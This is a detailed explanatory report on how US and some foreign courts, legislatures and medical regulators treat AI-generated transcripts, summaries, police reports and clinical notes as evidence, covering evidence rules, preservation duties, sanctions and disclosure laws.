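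A transcript is not a duplicate, because it leaves out tone and pauses and because software generated its words. It should not count as an original either. Rule 1001 treats a printout of electronically stored information as an original if it accurately reflects that information, and a proponent might argue that a transcript is, loosely, a printout of a sound file. But a printed email contains the same words as the stored email, while a transcript contains the software's best guess at what was said.

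The rule applies only to proof of what a recording contains. People who took part in a conversation can testify about it from memory even if a perfect recording exists, just as a witness can prove a payment without producing the receipt. The woman who stopped taking her blood thinner can tell the jury what she said to her doctor, and he can contradict her, without anyone playing the audio. A nurse who knew of the conversation only from hearing the audio later could not testify to what was said without it.

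It is less clear how Rule 1002 applies to the signed note. The clinic would offer it as the doctor's account of the visit, not as proof of what the recording contains. But software wrote the note from the audio, so if the doctor no longer remembers the visit, a lawyer could object that the clinic is in effect using a summary of the recording in place of the recording. The clinic's best reply is that the doctor heard the conversation himself and adopted the note. That will probably satisfy most judges, but the reply is weaker if he signed within seconds.

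### Transcripts as listening aids

Judges have long let jurors read a transcript while a recording plays, usually telling them to go by what they hear if the two differ. When the parties cannot agree on the wording, each side can give the jury its own version, an approach the Fifth Circuit endorsed in *United States v. Onori* (1976). Recordings in a foreign language are the main exception. Jurors who cannot understand the speakers have to rely on the translation, so courts admit it as evidence.

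Until recently, federal judges handled illustrative aids under their general power to control a trial. Glover, Patel and Yu (2025) explain in *How New Rule On Illustrative Aids Is Faring In Federal Courts* that Rule 107, which took effect in December 2024, set the first codified standards for them. Under *Rule 107. Illustrative Aids*, a judge may allow an aid unless dangers such as misleading the jury substantially outweigh its usefulness. The aid is not evidence, and jurors cannot take it into the jury room unless all parties consent or the judge finds good cause.

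The committee's note mentions drawings, charts and computer simulations but not transcripts. But a transcript that jurors read only to follow the audio seems to fit the definition. If so, the limit on taking it into the jury room would be valuable for AI transcripts, because jurors who heard a recording once could otherwise reread a mistaken line for days.

A party with only a machine's transcript is in a weaker position. In *Dixon v. Royal Live Oaks Academy of the Arts* (2024), a federal court in South Carolina declined to consider auto-generated transcripts when deciding whether the case needed a trial because they contained "errors", according to Bloomberg Law's *AI Notetaking Poses Wiretapping, Discovery, and Ethical Pitfalls*.

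A New Jersey lawsuit may test the point further. Clifford Chance's *When AI Joins the Meeting* (2026) describes a video call that a Ms Waninger left early. Fireflies.ai, an AI meeting assistant, kept transcribing and later sent her the whole transcript, in which a participant hoped that a replacement candidate would be a "strapping young man". She sued in August 2026, alleging that her employer had dismissed her because of her gender. Unlike the patient in the blood thinner example, she cannot testify to the words from memory, because she had left the call. If the defence disputes the wording or the speaker, she will need the recording or a witness who stayed on the call.

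### The rest of the conversation

A recording can mislead if a party plays only part of it. Suppose the clinic plays ten seconds in which the woman says she has the pills at home, and stops before she adds that she no longer takes them. Under Rule 106, the rule of completeness, she can require the clinic to introduce the next sentence at the same time if fairness calls for it. An amendment that took effect on December 1, 2023 lets her do so over a hearsay objection (reproduced in Carolina Academic Press, *Amendments to the Federal Rules of Evidence*, 2023). The amended rule also covers unrecorded spoken statements.

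The rule of completeness could become useful against AI summaries. If a clinic introduces a 350-word note of a 12-minute visit, the patient can argue that the jury should hear the omitted passage alongside it. But she would have to know what the note left out, and the clinic would have to have kept that part of the recording.

### Does an AI summary of long recordings qualify under Rule 1006?

Federal law lets a summary stand in for recordings when there are too many to examine conveniently in court. Since December 2024, *Rule 1006. Summaries to Prove Content* has stated that such a summary is evidence, whether or not the jury sees the underlying material. Judges may no longer tell jurors to disregard it as proof. The committee added this language because some courts had treated these summaries only as aids.

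A scribe's note of one visit does not qualify to replace the recording, because a jury can listen to 12 minutes of audio. But if prosecutors accused a clinic of billing for advice it never gave, and had recordings of 200 visits of that length, the jury would have 40 hours of audio to hear. An AI summary of all 200 would save the jury a lot of time.

The rule does not require a person to write the summary. The underlying recordings must be admissible, so the hearsay rules still apply to what people say on them. Some courts have added requirements. In *United States v. Bray* (1998), the Sixth Circuit required the summary to be accurate and to be introduced by a witness who had supervised its preparation. An employee who only uploaded 200 files and started the software would have done little supervision. A witness who had compared the summary with the recordings would be far better, but a full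 comparison means listening to all 40 hours.

Checking a sample takes less work than checking every entry, but it is less convincing than it sounds. If a paralegal checked 20 of the 200 entries and found no errors, the true error rate could be as high as about 14% at the usual 95% confidence level (1 − 0.05^(1/20)), or up to 28 wrong entries in 200 visits.

The form of the summary also matters. A table listing each visit, whether the doctor gave the advice, and the minute at which he gave it is close to the charts that accountants make from invoices. The other side can check any line in seconds. A paragraph stating that the doctors "rarely discussed diet" depends on what counts as "rarely" and "discussed", so the other side cannot disprove it with any single recording. According to the committee's note, a summary that is argumentative or does not accurately reflect the material may fail under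 Rule 403, which lets judges exclude unfairly prejudicial evidence. But Rule 403 favours admission, because judges may exclude a summary on this ground only if the danger of prejudice *substantially* outweighs its value. An opponent who finds a few errors may only be able to argue about them before the jury.

The rule is much stricter about access. The proponent must make the originals or duplicates available to the other parties at a reasonable time and place, and the judge must make sure everyone has a fair chance to evaluate the summary. Providing AI transcripts of the 200 visits would not be enough, because they are not duplicates of the recordings. Handing over 40 hours of audio the night before trial would not be reasonable either.

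Rule 1006 does not mention the prompt, the software's settings or earlier versions of the summary, although a different prompt could have produced a different account of the same visits. The other side would have to ask for these through discovery, the stage at which parties exchange evidence. The law on whether they must be handed over is unsettled. Kelly Twigger, who hosts a podcast on electronic discovery, reported a magistrate judge's order that an expert's AI prompts were discoverable. The district judge put that order on hold on June 3, 2026.

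State courts may differ from federal courts on these points. According to Colorado Judicial Branch (2025), the state's evidence committee had not proposed matching the federal changes to Rules 107 and 1006 but planned to reconsider them at its next meeting.

| Use of the AI text | Must the recording still exist? | Is the text evidence? |
|---|---|---|
| Listening aid | Yes, and the jury hears it | No |
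| Rule 1006 summary | Yes, and the other side can examine it | Yes |
| Substitute for a lost recording (Rule 1004) | No | Yes |

### When the recording is gone

Rule 1004 lets a party prove a recording's content without the original in four situations. The UNC School of Government's *Other Evidence of Contents [Rule 1004]* (2023), which covers North Carolina's very similar version, summarises these as cases where the original is lost or destroyed, is impossible to obtain, is in the opponent's possession, or concerns only a side issue. The exception for lost or destroyed originals does not apply if the proponent lost or destroyed them in bad faith.

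Routine deletion is rarely bad faith, so a clinic that deleted its audio on schedule can offer the transcript in its place. The woman can offer the transcript too, and more easily, because she deleted nothing. If the clinic still has the audio and will not produce it after proper notice that its content will be at issue, she can use other evidence under the exception for originals in an opponent's hands.

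Federal Rule of Evidence 1004 treats a careful transcript, an AI summary and a nurse's recollection of the audio equally as substitutes for a lost recording, and under Rule 1008 the jury decides whether the substitute accurately reflects what was lost. Oddly, a party that kept its recordings has to share them before using an AI summary under Rule 1006, while a party that innocently lost them can offer the same summary under Rule 1004 without sharing anything. The second summary may well persuade a jury less, but it is also much harder to prove wrong without the recordings to check it against.

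### When the duty to preserve begins

In federal civil cases, the duty to preserve evidence begins when a party reasonably anticipates a lawsuit, which may be months before anyone files one. A letter from a lawyer starts the duty, and a specific complaint from a harmed patient probably does too. From then on, the party must suspend any automatic deletion that would destroy relevant material, a step called a litigation hold.

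Automatic deletion normally breaches no duty to preserve evidence if it happens before that duty begins. Favro's *Recent Cases Spotlight Retention Lessons for AI Content from Video Recordings* describes two rulings from August 2025. Tuskegee University permanently deleted its Zoom recordings after 60 days, and a man who had joined a 2022 call with its general counsel wanted the video for his lawsuit. The court refused sanctions because the recording had been deleted months before the university learned of the suit. In *Malhotra v. CVS Health*, the company did not record Teams meetings unless a user chose to, and it deleted Teams messages after 90 days. Even on the view most favourable to the employee suing it, the material would have been deleted at least two months before the duty began.

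Neither case involved AI transcripts or summaries, but the reasoning should apply to them because it depends on dates, not on who wrote the record. Favro, a lawyer writing for a discovery company, advises businesses to consider deleting transcripts and summaries periodically, partly because they may contain errors that could cause trouble in litigation. This is sensible for a company managing its own risk, but transcript errors are hardest to correct without the recording, and a business that deleted its audio but kept its summaries would make the errors in them permanent.

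According to *Rule 37(e)*, an article in the journal *Judicature*, a court may infer that a party acted deliberately if it knew of a separate legal duty to keep a record, usually honoured that duty, and ignored it this time. If the duty exists to protect people like the injured person, the court may also conclude that a lawsuit by that person was foreseeable. So a law requiring clinics to keep audio for a year could affect lawsuits even if it did not mention litigation.

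### Cures and punishments under Rule 37(e)

Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure sets the consequences when a party loses electronic information that it should have preserved. It applies only if the party failed to take reasonable steps to preserve the information and further discovery cannot restore or replace it (*Amended Rule 37(e)*). *Rethinking Discovery Obligations for Modern Digital Files* (National Law Review, 2025) reports that in *Hubbard v. Crow*, a dispute over an unedited podcast recording, the court denied sanctions because the defendant had not shown that the recording was irreplaceable.

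If the loss harms the other side's case, the judge may order measures "no greater than necessary to cure the prejudice", such as letting the parties tell the jury about the loss or barring the party at fault from offering certain evidence. The judge may impose severe sanctions only after finding that the party at fault intended to deprive the other side of the information. The judge may then presume that the lost information was unfavourable, tell the jury that it may or must presume so, or end the case, according to the blog e-Discovery Team. Allman (2024) calls the standard "specific intent", and even gross negligence does not meet it.

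A late litigation hold often leads to the milder measures. Sidley's *September's Notable Cases and Events in eDiscovery* (2024) summarises a New York case in which the defendant extended its hold to certain employees three days after their data was lost. The court granted sanctions but found no intent to deprive the other party of the evidence, because the defendant had credible explanations for the delay.

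### The blood thinner visit, twice

Suppose the clinic's software deletes the audio and the transcript on day 14, and the clinic keeps only the signed note, which wrongly lists the drug as current. In the first version, the woman has her stroke on day 30 and her lawyer writes to the clinic on day 60. On day 14, nobody at the clinic knew that the note was wrong or that she would be harmed. Her lawyer could argue that clinics are sued often enough to expect a lawsuit, but courts look for a particular dispute, and a duty based on the general risk of lawsuits would oblige every business to keep everything. The woman is left with her own testimony and any pharmacy record showing that she did not refill the prescription.

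In the second version, she has the stroke on day 8. On day 10 her husband writes to the clinic that she had told the doctor she was off the drug, and he asks for the recording. Nobody pauses the deletion, and the audio is erased on day 14 as before. The clinic had four days to stop the deletion, which would probably have taken only one message to the software company that held the file.

| | No complaint by day 14 | Complaint on day 10, staff forget the hold | Complaint on day 10, manager plays the audio on day 11 and lets it go |
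|---|---|---|---|
| Duty to preserve on day 14 | Probably none | Yes | Yes |
| Rule 37(e) | Does not apply | Measures to cure the prejudice | Severe sanctions, if the judge finds intent |
| What she can tell the jury | What she remembers saying | Also that the clinic lost the audio | The judge may also tell jurors to presume that the audio supported her |
| Clinic's use of other proof of the recording | Allowed | Allowed | Barred, if the judge finds bad faith |

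The difference between the last two columns depends on the manager's state of mind, and the best evidence of that may be the software's audit log. An entry showing that she played the file on day 11 would be damaging, though she could still say she had not known about the deletion date.

The last row matters less than it appears to, because the best evidence rule would not stop the doctor from testifying about the visit from memory, even if the clinic deleted the audio in bad faith. He would be describing the conversation, not the recording. Rule 37(e) is a more serious risk for the clinic.

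If the transcript had survived, the clinic could argue that the information was not lost. It would then be relying on the only document that contains her sentence about stopping the drug.

A malpractice suit like this one would often go to a state court, which would apply the state's own rules on lost evidence instead of Rule 37(e). Some states allow a jury to draw an adverse inference when evidence is lost through carelessness, which would help her in the situation in the middle column.

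### Lost recordings in criminal cases

A person accused of a crime can have less protection than the woman in the second version. In *Arizona v. Youngblood* (1988), police had failed to refrigerate the clothing of a boy who had been sexually assaulted, and the defendant argued that proper tests on it might have cleared him. The trial judge told jurors they could hold the loss against the state, but they convicted him. The Supreme Court held that losing potentially useful evidence does not violate due process unless the accused shows that the police acted in bad faith. In 2000, newer DNA testing on the degraded samples cleared him.

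Routine destruction is not bad faith for this purpose. In *Illinois v. Fisher* (2004), police destroyed suspected cocaine under their normal procedures while the defendant's old request for the evidence was still pending, and the Supreme Court still required proof of bad faith. A company that did the same in a civil case would have breached its duty to preserve the evidence.

Bad faith under *Youngblood* depends on what the police knew about the evidence when they lost it. Machine transcripts make bad faith harder to prove. Suppose a suspect says "I was not there", the software drops the "not", and the department deletes the audio on schedule. An officer who read only the transcript would have believed the recording was a confession. The accused could not show that the officer knew the recording would help the defence.

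Some state courts reject *Youngblood* under their own constitutions. In *State v. Ferguson* (1999), Tennessee's supreme court told judges to weigh how negligent the state was, how important the missing evidence was given the reliability of the remaining substitutes, and how strong the rest of the case is. That approach suits AI transcripts better than *Youngblood* does, because a judge could consider the software's error rate without having to decide what an officer knew.

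### Rulings on prompts and AI documents

Courts have so far applied the ordinary discovery rules to material that people create with AI tools. K&L Gates' *Is AI-Generated Content Discoverable?* (2026) advises companies to treat relevant prompts, outputs and activity logs like any other electronic records, but adds that preserving all of them is rarely reasonable. In September 2025, a judge denied OpenAI's request for records from the New York Times' internal AI tools, finding it irrelevant and disproportionate. The newspaper had estimated that reviewing about 80,000 entries would take more than 1,300 hours.

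A party may also have to preserve material that it never has to hand over. ABA Journal's *Use humans, not AI, to take meeting notes, attorneys say* reports that a New York federal court found in February 2026 that AI-created documents an executive had sent to his lawyer were not privileged, while a Detroit judge found that a woman representing herself did not have to turn over her ChatGPT transcripts about her case. Forrest and Caravello, in *AI Tools, Privilege, and Work Product*, attribute the different outcomes in these cases, *United States v. Heppner* and *Warner v. Gilbarco*, partly to different facts. According to *An Overview of GenAI Issues in the Courtroom*, Warner was suing her former employer for discrimination and retaliation, and the company had asked for all documents and information about her use of AI tools in the lawsuit.

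Courts respond far more harshly to deliberate deletion. In *Miller v. Regions Bank*, an Alabama lawyer filed a brief containing false legal authority, then deleted his ChatGPT account. The judge found that he did so to destroy evidence of how he had misused AI. In May 2026 the judge publicly reprimanded him, disqualified him from the case and suspended him from practice for six months, according to eDiscovery Today's *Career-Altering Sanctions Imposed on Counsel for Deleting ChatGPT Account* (2026). The judge stressed in the opinion that lawyers may use such tools responsibly and that the penalty was partly for destroying evidence during the court's investigation.

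However, a company that keeps every recording to protect itself in one lawsuit may face another under privacy law. In August 2026 a federal judge in California let a proposed class action against Otter.ai, a transcription company, proceed. She found that the plaintiffs had plausibly alleged an injury from the recording, transcription and retention of private conversations without their consent, according to MLex's *US judge allows core privacy claims against Otter.ai to proceed* (2026).

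### The order to preserve ChatGPT's logs

The most far-reaching preservation order of this kind came in the copyright litigation against OpenAI. The New York Times sued in December 2023. It and other news organisations wanted ChatGPT's output logs, the stored record of its answers, to show that the chatbot had reproduced their articles. OpenAI normally removed deleted chats from its systems within 30 days.

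In January 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang refused to order OpenAI to preserve everything and asked whether it could instead set aside or anonymise the chats that users had asked it to delete. After months without a clear answer, she ordered it on May 13 to keep all output logs that it would otherwise delete, even where a user had asked for deletion or a privacy law might require it (*In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation*, Wang 2025).

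OpenAI objected that it was already keeping tens of billions of conversations, so the deleted ones would add nothing. Three days later, Wang doubted this. She gave the example of a user who had found a way to read paywalled articles through ChatGPT, heard about the lawsuit and deleted his chats. If people with something to hide are more likely to delete their chats, the surviving logs are a biased sample, however many there are. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025) reports that the district judge, Sidney Stein, left the order in place in June, calling it a "permissible inference" that some users would delete chats because they may have been infringing copyright.

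The judges had a good argument about sampling, but they relied on inference because nobody had compared the two sets of logs. Wang treated this as an open question and asked the parties to propose a way to find out. In *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025), OpenAI called the demand an overreach that conflicted with its privacy promises. It said the order covered its consumer plans and much of its developer service, but not its Enterprise and Edu plans or customers whose data it never stored.

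The two sides agreed to end the obligation. The Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025), dated October 9, allowed OpenAI to resume normal deletion of new chats as of September 26. OpenAI had to keep what it had already set aside, except chats from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. It also had to continue preserving logs from accounts linked to websites the news organisations had listed. The agreement did not change either side's duties under Rule 37(e).

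Wang ordered OpenAI to produce millions of the remaining logs in anonymised form. In March 2026 she added 88 million logs from before OpenAI introduced a filter against reproducing protected text, but put off a decision on sanctions, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026).

In July the news organisations asked for sanctions again. Their *Memorandum of Law in Support of News Plaintiffs' Motion for Sanctions* (2026) alleges that OpenAI deleted or compressed billions of conversations, making them unsearchable, and that deletions continued after the May 2025 order. The organisations want the judge to bar OpenAI from relying on the agreed sample of 20 million logs, and to find that the full logs would have shown substantial copying of their work. They ask for these measures both to cure prejudice and to punish intentional loss, so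 the judge could grant some of them without deciding whether OpenAI meant to destroy evidence.

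## How are AI-drafted police reports and court transcripts handled?

Utah and California were the first US states to regulate AI-drafted police reports. Of the two, only California makes police keep the software's first draft. Courts control their own transcripts more tightly, because a transcript becomes official only when a person checks it against notes or a recording and certifies it.

### From body camera to police report

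Nearly all criminal convictions come from guilty pleas, so the police report is often the main account used to settle a case, as Fradella and White (2026) point out in *AI is writing police reports*. Officers who testify months later usually rely on the report for the details, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *How to Safely Bring AI into Law Enforcement*, and investigators study it when someone accuses an officer of misconduct.

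Axon's Draft One uses a variant of ChatGPT to write a draft report from the body camera's audio, without processing the video. If a man silently raises his hands, the draft will not mention it unless someone speaks about it, so the officer has to add it. The draft includes prompts for such details, but the officer can delete the prompts. The officer then signs the closing statement and copies the text into the department's records system. A spokesman told Westword that police in Aurora, Colorado, first paste the draft into a Word document and edit it there.

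Officers vary in how much they add to AI drafts. Fradella and White report that in a pilot in Warren, Michigan, some officers wrote as little as 10% of the narrative themselves. Axon told one Colorado department that, on at least three occasions, a software bug had let officers bypass the safeguards against submitting unread drafts.

In October 2026, Australia's ABC News reported an error that an officer found while testing Draft One on a past case. The draft stated that someone with a hidden firearm had previously threatened a woman's life. According to the officer, she had said on camera that there were "no threats or anything like that". Unlike a report of an officer turning into a frog, this error was plausible, so a supervisor would have no reason to question it.

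### What the Electronic Frontier Foundation found

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group that opposes AI-written police reports, published an investigation of Draft One in July 2025. EFF had obtained emails, policies, software settings and user manuals from police departments and Axon. It found that the draft disappears when the officer closes the window and that the system stores no later versions.

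Draft One's audit log shows only whether an officer requested a draft, signed the closing statement or changed the settings. EFF found no feature that would let a department list all its AI-drafted reports. Police in Lafayette, Indiana, told EFF they could not produce such a list. The Palm Beach County Sheriff's Office in Florida could, because it adds a disclosure to every such report and could search for the words "Draft One". It found more than 3,000 reports from about four months. Axon tracked the use of Draft One internally, and it exported the data for one department that was struggling to answer a journalist's request.

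Axon employees have defended the company's choice not to save drafts. A senior product manager told a roundtable that "the last thing we want to do is create more disclosure headaches" for police and prosecutors. Another employee argued that an officer using a word processor would not have to save every version of a report.

An AI-drafted report is more like one that a colleague drafted and the officer signed than one written in a word processor, where every version is the officer's own work. If the colleague had not been at the scene, a court would probably want to know what the colleague wrote.

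### Why a defence lawyer wants the first draft

In a hypothetical traffic stop, an officer asks to look in the trunk. The driver replies, "I guess you're going to anyway." The officer finds drugs, and the signed report reads, "The driver consented to a search of the trunk." If the driver did not consent, a judge may exclude the drugs from the trial. The statement about consent could have entered the report in two ways.

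| | First draft | Signed report | What the lawyer would ask the officer |
|---|---|---|---|
| The officer edited the line | "The driver said, 'I guess you're going to anyway.'" | "The driver consented to a search of the trunk." | Why did you replace his words? |
| The software wrote the line | "The driver consented to a search of the trunk." | The same | Did you check this against the video? |

Without the AI draft, the lawyer cannot tell whether to question the officer's honesty or his care, and the officer can blame the software.

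The draft matters less if the body-camera video survives and someone watches it, because the video would show what the driver said. But a defence lawyer with dozens of clients may not have time to watch all of it. She can compare the draft with the final report in a few minutes and use the differences to decide which part of the video to play.

*Brady v. Maryland* (1963) requires prosecutors to disclose important evidence that favours the accused, but they cannot disclose a deleted AI draft. The accused would also struggle to get a remedy, since courts rarely treat automatic deletion as bad faith.

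### California's SB 524, clause by clause

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 524 on October 10, 2025, and it took effect in January 2026 as California's *Penal Code section 13663*.

California law requires every police agency to have a policy that AI-assisted reports name each AI program used and include the statement "This report was written either fully or in part using artificial intelligence." *Calif. passes transparency requirements for police use of generative AI report writing*, an Associated Press story on Gov1, describes this as a disclosure on every page, but the law also allows it to appear once in the body of the report.

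The officer must sign to verify that he reviewed the report and that its facts "are true and correct". He promises more here than in Draft One's standard closing statement, which covers only his recollection. A careful officer would replay the recording before signing, but the law doesn't require it.

The agency must keep the first draft for as long as it keeps the official report. The law defines the first draft as the initial text "produced solely by artificial intelligence". Read literally, this requires the agency to keep only the first draft even if an officer generates three at different levels of detail and uses the third.

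An AI draft of a police report does not count as the officer's statement, so lawyers should not be able to use it as an earlier inconsistent statement. That is fair to an officer who deleted a false line, though a lawyer could probably still ask why the officer made a particular edit.

**Audit trail.** For the same period, the agency must keep a record of who used the AI and which footage went into the report. The record need not include the software version, the settings or the time the officer spent on the draft. This rule also doesn't require the agency to keep the footage itself. A separate section of the Penal Code tells departments to consider keeping footage of arrests for at least two years, which may be shorter than the time they keep the report.

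Vendors of the software may not sell or share police data, except for the agency's own purposes or under a court order. They may use the data to fix problems, reduce bias, improve accuracy and refine the system.

The law covers software that drafts reports from body or dashboard camera recordings or turns an officer's dictation into a report. It may not cover an officer who types notes into a general chatbot and asks for a narrative.

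The section sets no penalty and does not bar prosecutors from using a report that breaks the rules. Its practical effect will depend on whether defence lawyers ask for the drafts.

Before the law passed, EFF pointed out that Draft One, as it then worked, could not comply. Axon could solve this by storing the draft. A department could also save an untouched copy, as Aurora's officers could do when they paste the text into Word, but every officer would have to remember to do it.

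### Utah, Wyoming and the prosecutors

Utah acted before California. The Utah Legislature's *Law Enforcement Usage of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) took effect on May 7, 2025. State senator Stephanie Pitcher, who sponsored the law, is a former prosecutor who knew of several agencies using Draft One, according to Route Fifty's *Deepfakes, policing, mental health and more* (2025). The law covers any law enforcement record that generative AI helped create, so it would apply to the officer with the chatbot, but it requires much less than California's law.

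| | California | Utah | Wyoming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure of AI use | Yes, naming each program | Yes, a general disclaimer | No specific law |
| Officer's promise | Reviewed the report, and its facts are true | Read and reviewed it for accuracy | No specific law |
| First draft | Agency must keep it | No requirement | No specific law |
| Audit trail | User and footage | No requirement | No specific law |

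Pitcher returned in 2026 with a bill that would have required agencies to publish their AI policies. The Senate passed it 28–0 in February, but it did not become law. The House returned it to the Senate, which filed it on March 6, according to FastDemocracy's *Law Enforcement Artificial Intelligence Amendments* (2026).

Police in Casper, Evanston and Sheridan, Wyoming, were testing AI tools in August 2026, according to SmarterArticles' *AI Police Reports and Fair Trials* (2026), a blog post that draws on reporting by Cowboy State Daily. Gay Woodhouse, a former state attorney general, told the newspaper that it would "be awful to lose a case because you used AI and didn't disclose it".

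Police need prosecutors to file charges, so prosecutors can set rules for AI-drafted reports without waiting for a law. The prosecutor's office in King County, Washington, which includes Seattle, told police that it would not accept any report narrative written with AI's help. The office wrote in its memo that it did not fear new technology and hoped such reports would become reliable enough to use. The district attorney in Santa Clara County, California, only suggested that police disclose the use of Draft One in each report. In Michigan, where a small but growing number of departments use AI for reports, the Wayne County prosecutor urged caution, according to Jones (2026) in *Michigan officers turn to AI for police reports*.

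A refusal like King County's depends on officers admitting that they used AI. Experienced supervisors can't tell from the text alone.

### Do the tools save time or improve reports?

*A Good College Essay but a Bad Police Report*, a 2026 experiment by the criminologist Ian Adams and his co-authors, found that supervisors did no better than chance at identifying AI-drafted police reports. The 92 supervisors, who had approved reports for an average of 21.8 years, rated 80 reports without knowing which ones involved AI. Officers had written 20 of them with Draft One.

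Supervisors rated the AI-assisted police reports significantly lower on accuracy. According to the ACLU, a civil liberties group, the effect would move a typical report from about the 50th percentile to the 36th. But the two kinds of report did not differ on the overall quality score, and the supervisors approved about 22% of each.

The accuracy result is suggestive but not strong. Its p-value of 0.038 means that a difference this large would appear by chance about one time in 26 if AI made no difference. The researchers tested six qualities, and six independent tests at the 0.05 threshold would produce at least one false alarm about 26% of the time (1 − 0.95⁶). All six ratings leaned against AI, but the same supervisors gave them all, so they are not independent evidence. The supervisors were judging how accurate a report seemed, and the study's abstract does not mention a comparison with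 the video.

The supervisors rated the AI-assisted reports as less complete, as one would expect from software that cannot see the video, but approved them at the same rate. This may matter more than the first finding, because a department that relies on supervisors to catch missing facts is probably expecting too much of them.

Reported time savings depend heavily on who measures them. Axon advertises that police in Fort Collins, Colorado, cut their report-writing time by 82%, but Proof News' *Can AI Replace Cops’ Work?* reports that this figure came from officers' own estimates. *Auto-Drafting Police Reports from Noisy ASR Outputs* (2025), written by the developers of another tool, reports that users claimed to save 21.93 minutes per report, or 41.81% of the usual time.

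Studies that timed officers have been less favourable. Adams, Barter and colleagues (2024), in *No Man's Hand*, ran a randomised trial at the police department in Manchester, New Hampshire, measuring the time from when officers opened each report to when they filed it. Across 85 officers and 755 reports, Draft One did not make them faster. Anchorage police tried it for three months and decided not to keep it, according to Techdirt's *Anchorage Police Department* (2025). In Lafayette, an officer testing Form One, a simpler Axon product, complained that fixing its errors had turned a 30-second form into a three-minute one. Axon replied that Lafayette had early access to the tool, according to Techdirt's *Axon Insists Its AI Makes Police Reports Easier* (2026).

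Officers may feel that editing is faster than writing even when it is not. The tools have probably also improved since the Manchester trial, which ended before September 2024. But an officer who replays the footage to catch errors in a draft will lose most of the time the software saved.

### What makes a court transcript official

Under section 753 of Title 28 of the U.S. Code, a federal court transcript is official only if it comes from records certified by the court reporter or another person the court has designated. The certified transcript is then presumed correct, and anyone who disputes it has to show the error.

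A traditional court reporter types on a stenotype, a machine that records syllables in shorthand. Software turns the shorthand into words, and the reporter corrects the result. A voice writer repeats everything people say into a covered microphone, and speech recognition software writes it down. Courts have accepted software in transcripts for many years, but in both methods a trained person listens first and the software works from what that person types or says.

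Many courts have replaced the reporter with a recording system. These systems often give the judge, the witness and each lawyer a separate microphone and channel, which makes it much easier to tell who is speaking than on a body camera recording. If someone orders a transcript, a transcriber types it from the audio and certifies that it correctly represents the recording. Software can write the first draft without changing this arrangement, since the statute allows a court to make its record by shorthand, sound recording or "any other method", subject to the judiciary's regulations.

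A transcriber's signature is worth more than a police officer's or a doctor's in one respect, because she has the recording and can replay unclear answers. But checking five hours of testimony properly takes at least five hours, and a fluent draft will tempt her to skim, as it tempts a doctor.

Accuracy requirements mostly apply to people rather than finished transcripts. California's licensing test, for example, requires reporters to take down dictated testimony at 200 words a minute with 97.5% accuracy. A five-hour court day at 150 words a minute produces 45,000 words, so an unedited transcript at that standard would contain about 1,125 errors. The test measures whether a reporter can make a good draft, which she then corrects before certifying it. A court that buys speech recognition should probably treat the vendor's accuracy rate as a measure of draft quality too.

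### Alaska, California, and England and Wales

Alaska's courts have recorded their hearings since 1960, and transcribers type up the recordings when someone appeals. California still prefers human reporters. Its Government Code allows courts to record electronically when no reporter is available, but only in smaller civil cases and in prosecutions for misdemeanours or infractions. A parent in a custody case with no reporter may therefore have no official record, even if the courtroom has working microphones.

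Retention periods for the audio also vary. Federal law requires the court clerk to keep the original notes or recordings for at least ten years. California keeps official recordings of civil cases for five years, but lets courts destroy recordings of misdemeanour cases at any time after the case ends. Once a recording is destroyed, nobody can check a disputed line in the transcript against it.

In England and Wales, courts record civil hearings unless the judge directs otherwise, and a party can pay for a transcript. The Crown Court, which tries serious crimes, normally records any case that could go to the Court of Appeal. Private companies type the transcripts. If a judgment is delivered aloud, the judge also checks and approves its transcript. This sign-off has the same weakness as a doctor's, because the judge may be tempted to improve the wording. Witness testimony has no such approved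 version, so the recording remains the authority on what was said.

If the two sides in a federal appeal disagree about whether the transcript is accurate, the trial judge settles it. The judge can listen to the audio if there is any, but has to rely on the reporter if there are only a stenographer's notes. With an uncertified AI transcript and no audio, the judge would have only memory to go on.

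### Depositions

A deposition is sworn testimony that a witness gives before trial. Under Rule 30 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, the party that arranges it chooses whether to record it by audio, video or stenography. So a lawyer can record on video and have software draft the transcript, unless the court orders otherwise.

Software cannot replace the deposition officer, however, because a person with legal authority to administer oaths must put the witness under oath and certify that the record accurately reflects the testimony. The officer must also keep the stenographic notes or a copy of the recording, unless the parties agree or the court orders otherwise. If the witness or a party asks before the deposition ends, the witness gets 30 days to review the transcript or recording and list any changes, with reasons. During that review, a witness who said "I was not there" can restore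 a "not" that the software dropped. Patients and people named in police reports usually have no such chance to correct the record.

State rules on deposition transcripts differ. California requires stenography by a licensed reporter unless the parties agree or the court orders otherwise. Texas lets a party use a recording or a transcript made from it, but the judge can, for good reason, first require a complete transcript from a certified court reporter. In both states, a lawyer can use an AI transcript of a deposition video to prepare, but quoting it in a brief without checking the certified version is risky.

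In California, lawyers may not cite a rough deposition transcript to contradict the certified one, but police must keep the AI's first draft of a report for as long as the report exists. The difference makes sense because a deposition reporter is neutral, lawyers for both sides hear the testimony, and the notes or recording remain available for checking. By contrast, the officer who edits a police report is often the main witness against the person it describes, and that person had no say in the wording.

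## What do medical regulators require of a note written by AI?

Medical regulators treat the clinician who signs an AI-drafted note as its author. They agree less about whether the patient must consent to the recording and whether the note should disclose that software drafted it. In ordinary care, none of the regulators discussed here tells clinicians to check every draft against the recording. Clinical trials have stricter rules, because drug regulators want the original record or a verified copy.

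### Who is the author?

Hospitals that accept Medicare, the US health insurance programme for older people, must follow section 482.24 of Title 42 of the Code of Federal Regulations. It requires each entry in a patient's record to be complete, dated and timed, and "the person responsible for providing or evaluating the service provided" must authenticate it. Authenticating an entry here means signing it off, on paper or electronically, which is different from the authentication that a court requires under Rule 901.

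Under the regulation, authorship depends on who provided the care, so it doesn't matter who typed the entry. Medicare takes a similar approach to human scribes, who sit in on visits and write the notes. Its claims reviewers look for the treating doctor's signature and do not need the scribe's. By that logic, the doctor in the blood thinner example is the author of the false line even if he never read it. But a lawyer can call a human scribe as a witness and ask what the patient said. With an ambient scribe, the lawyer has only the files it leaves.

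Medicare's instructions to hospital inspectors bar doctors from signing entries they cannot yet review, such as untranscribed dictation. So a hospital could not let its doctors approve AI drafts in advance. A doctor who opened a draft and signed it three seconds later would probably comply, because he could have reviewed it.

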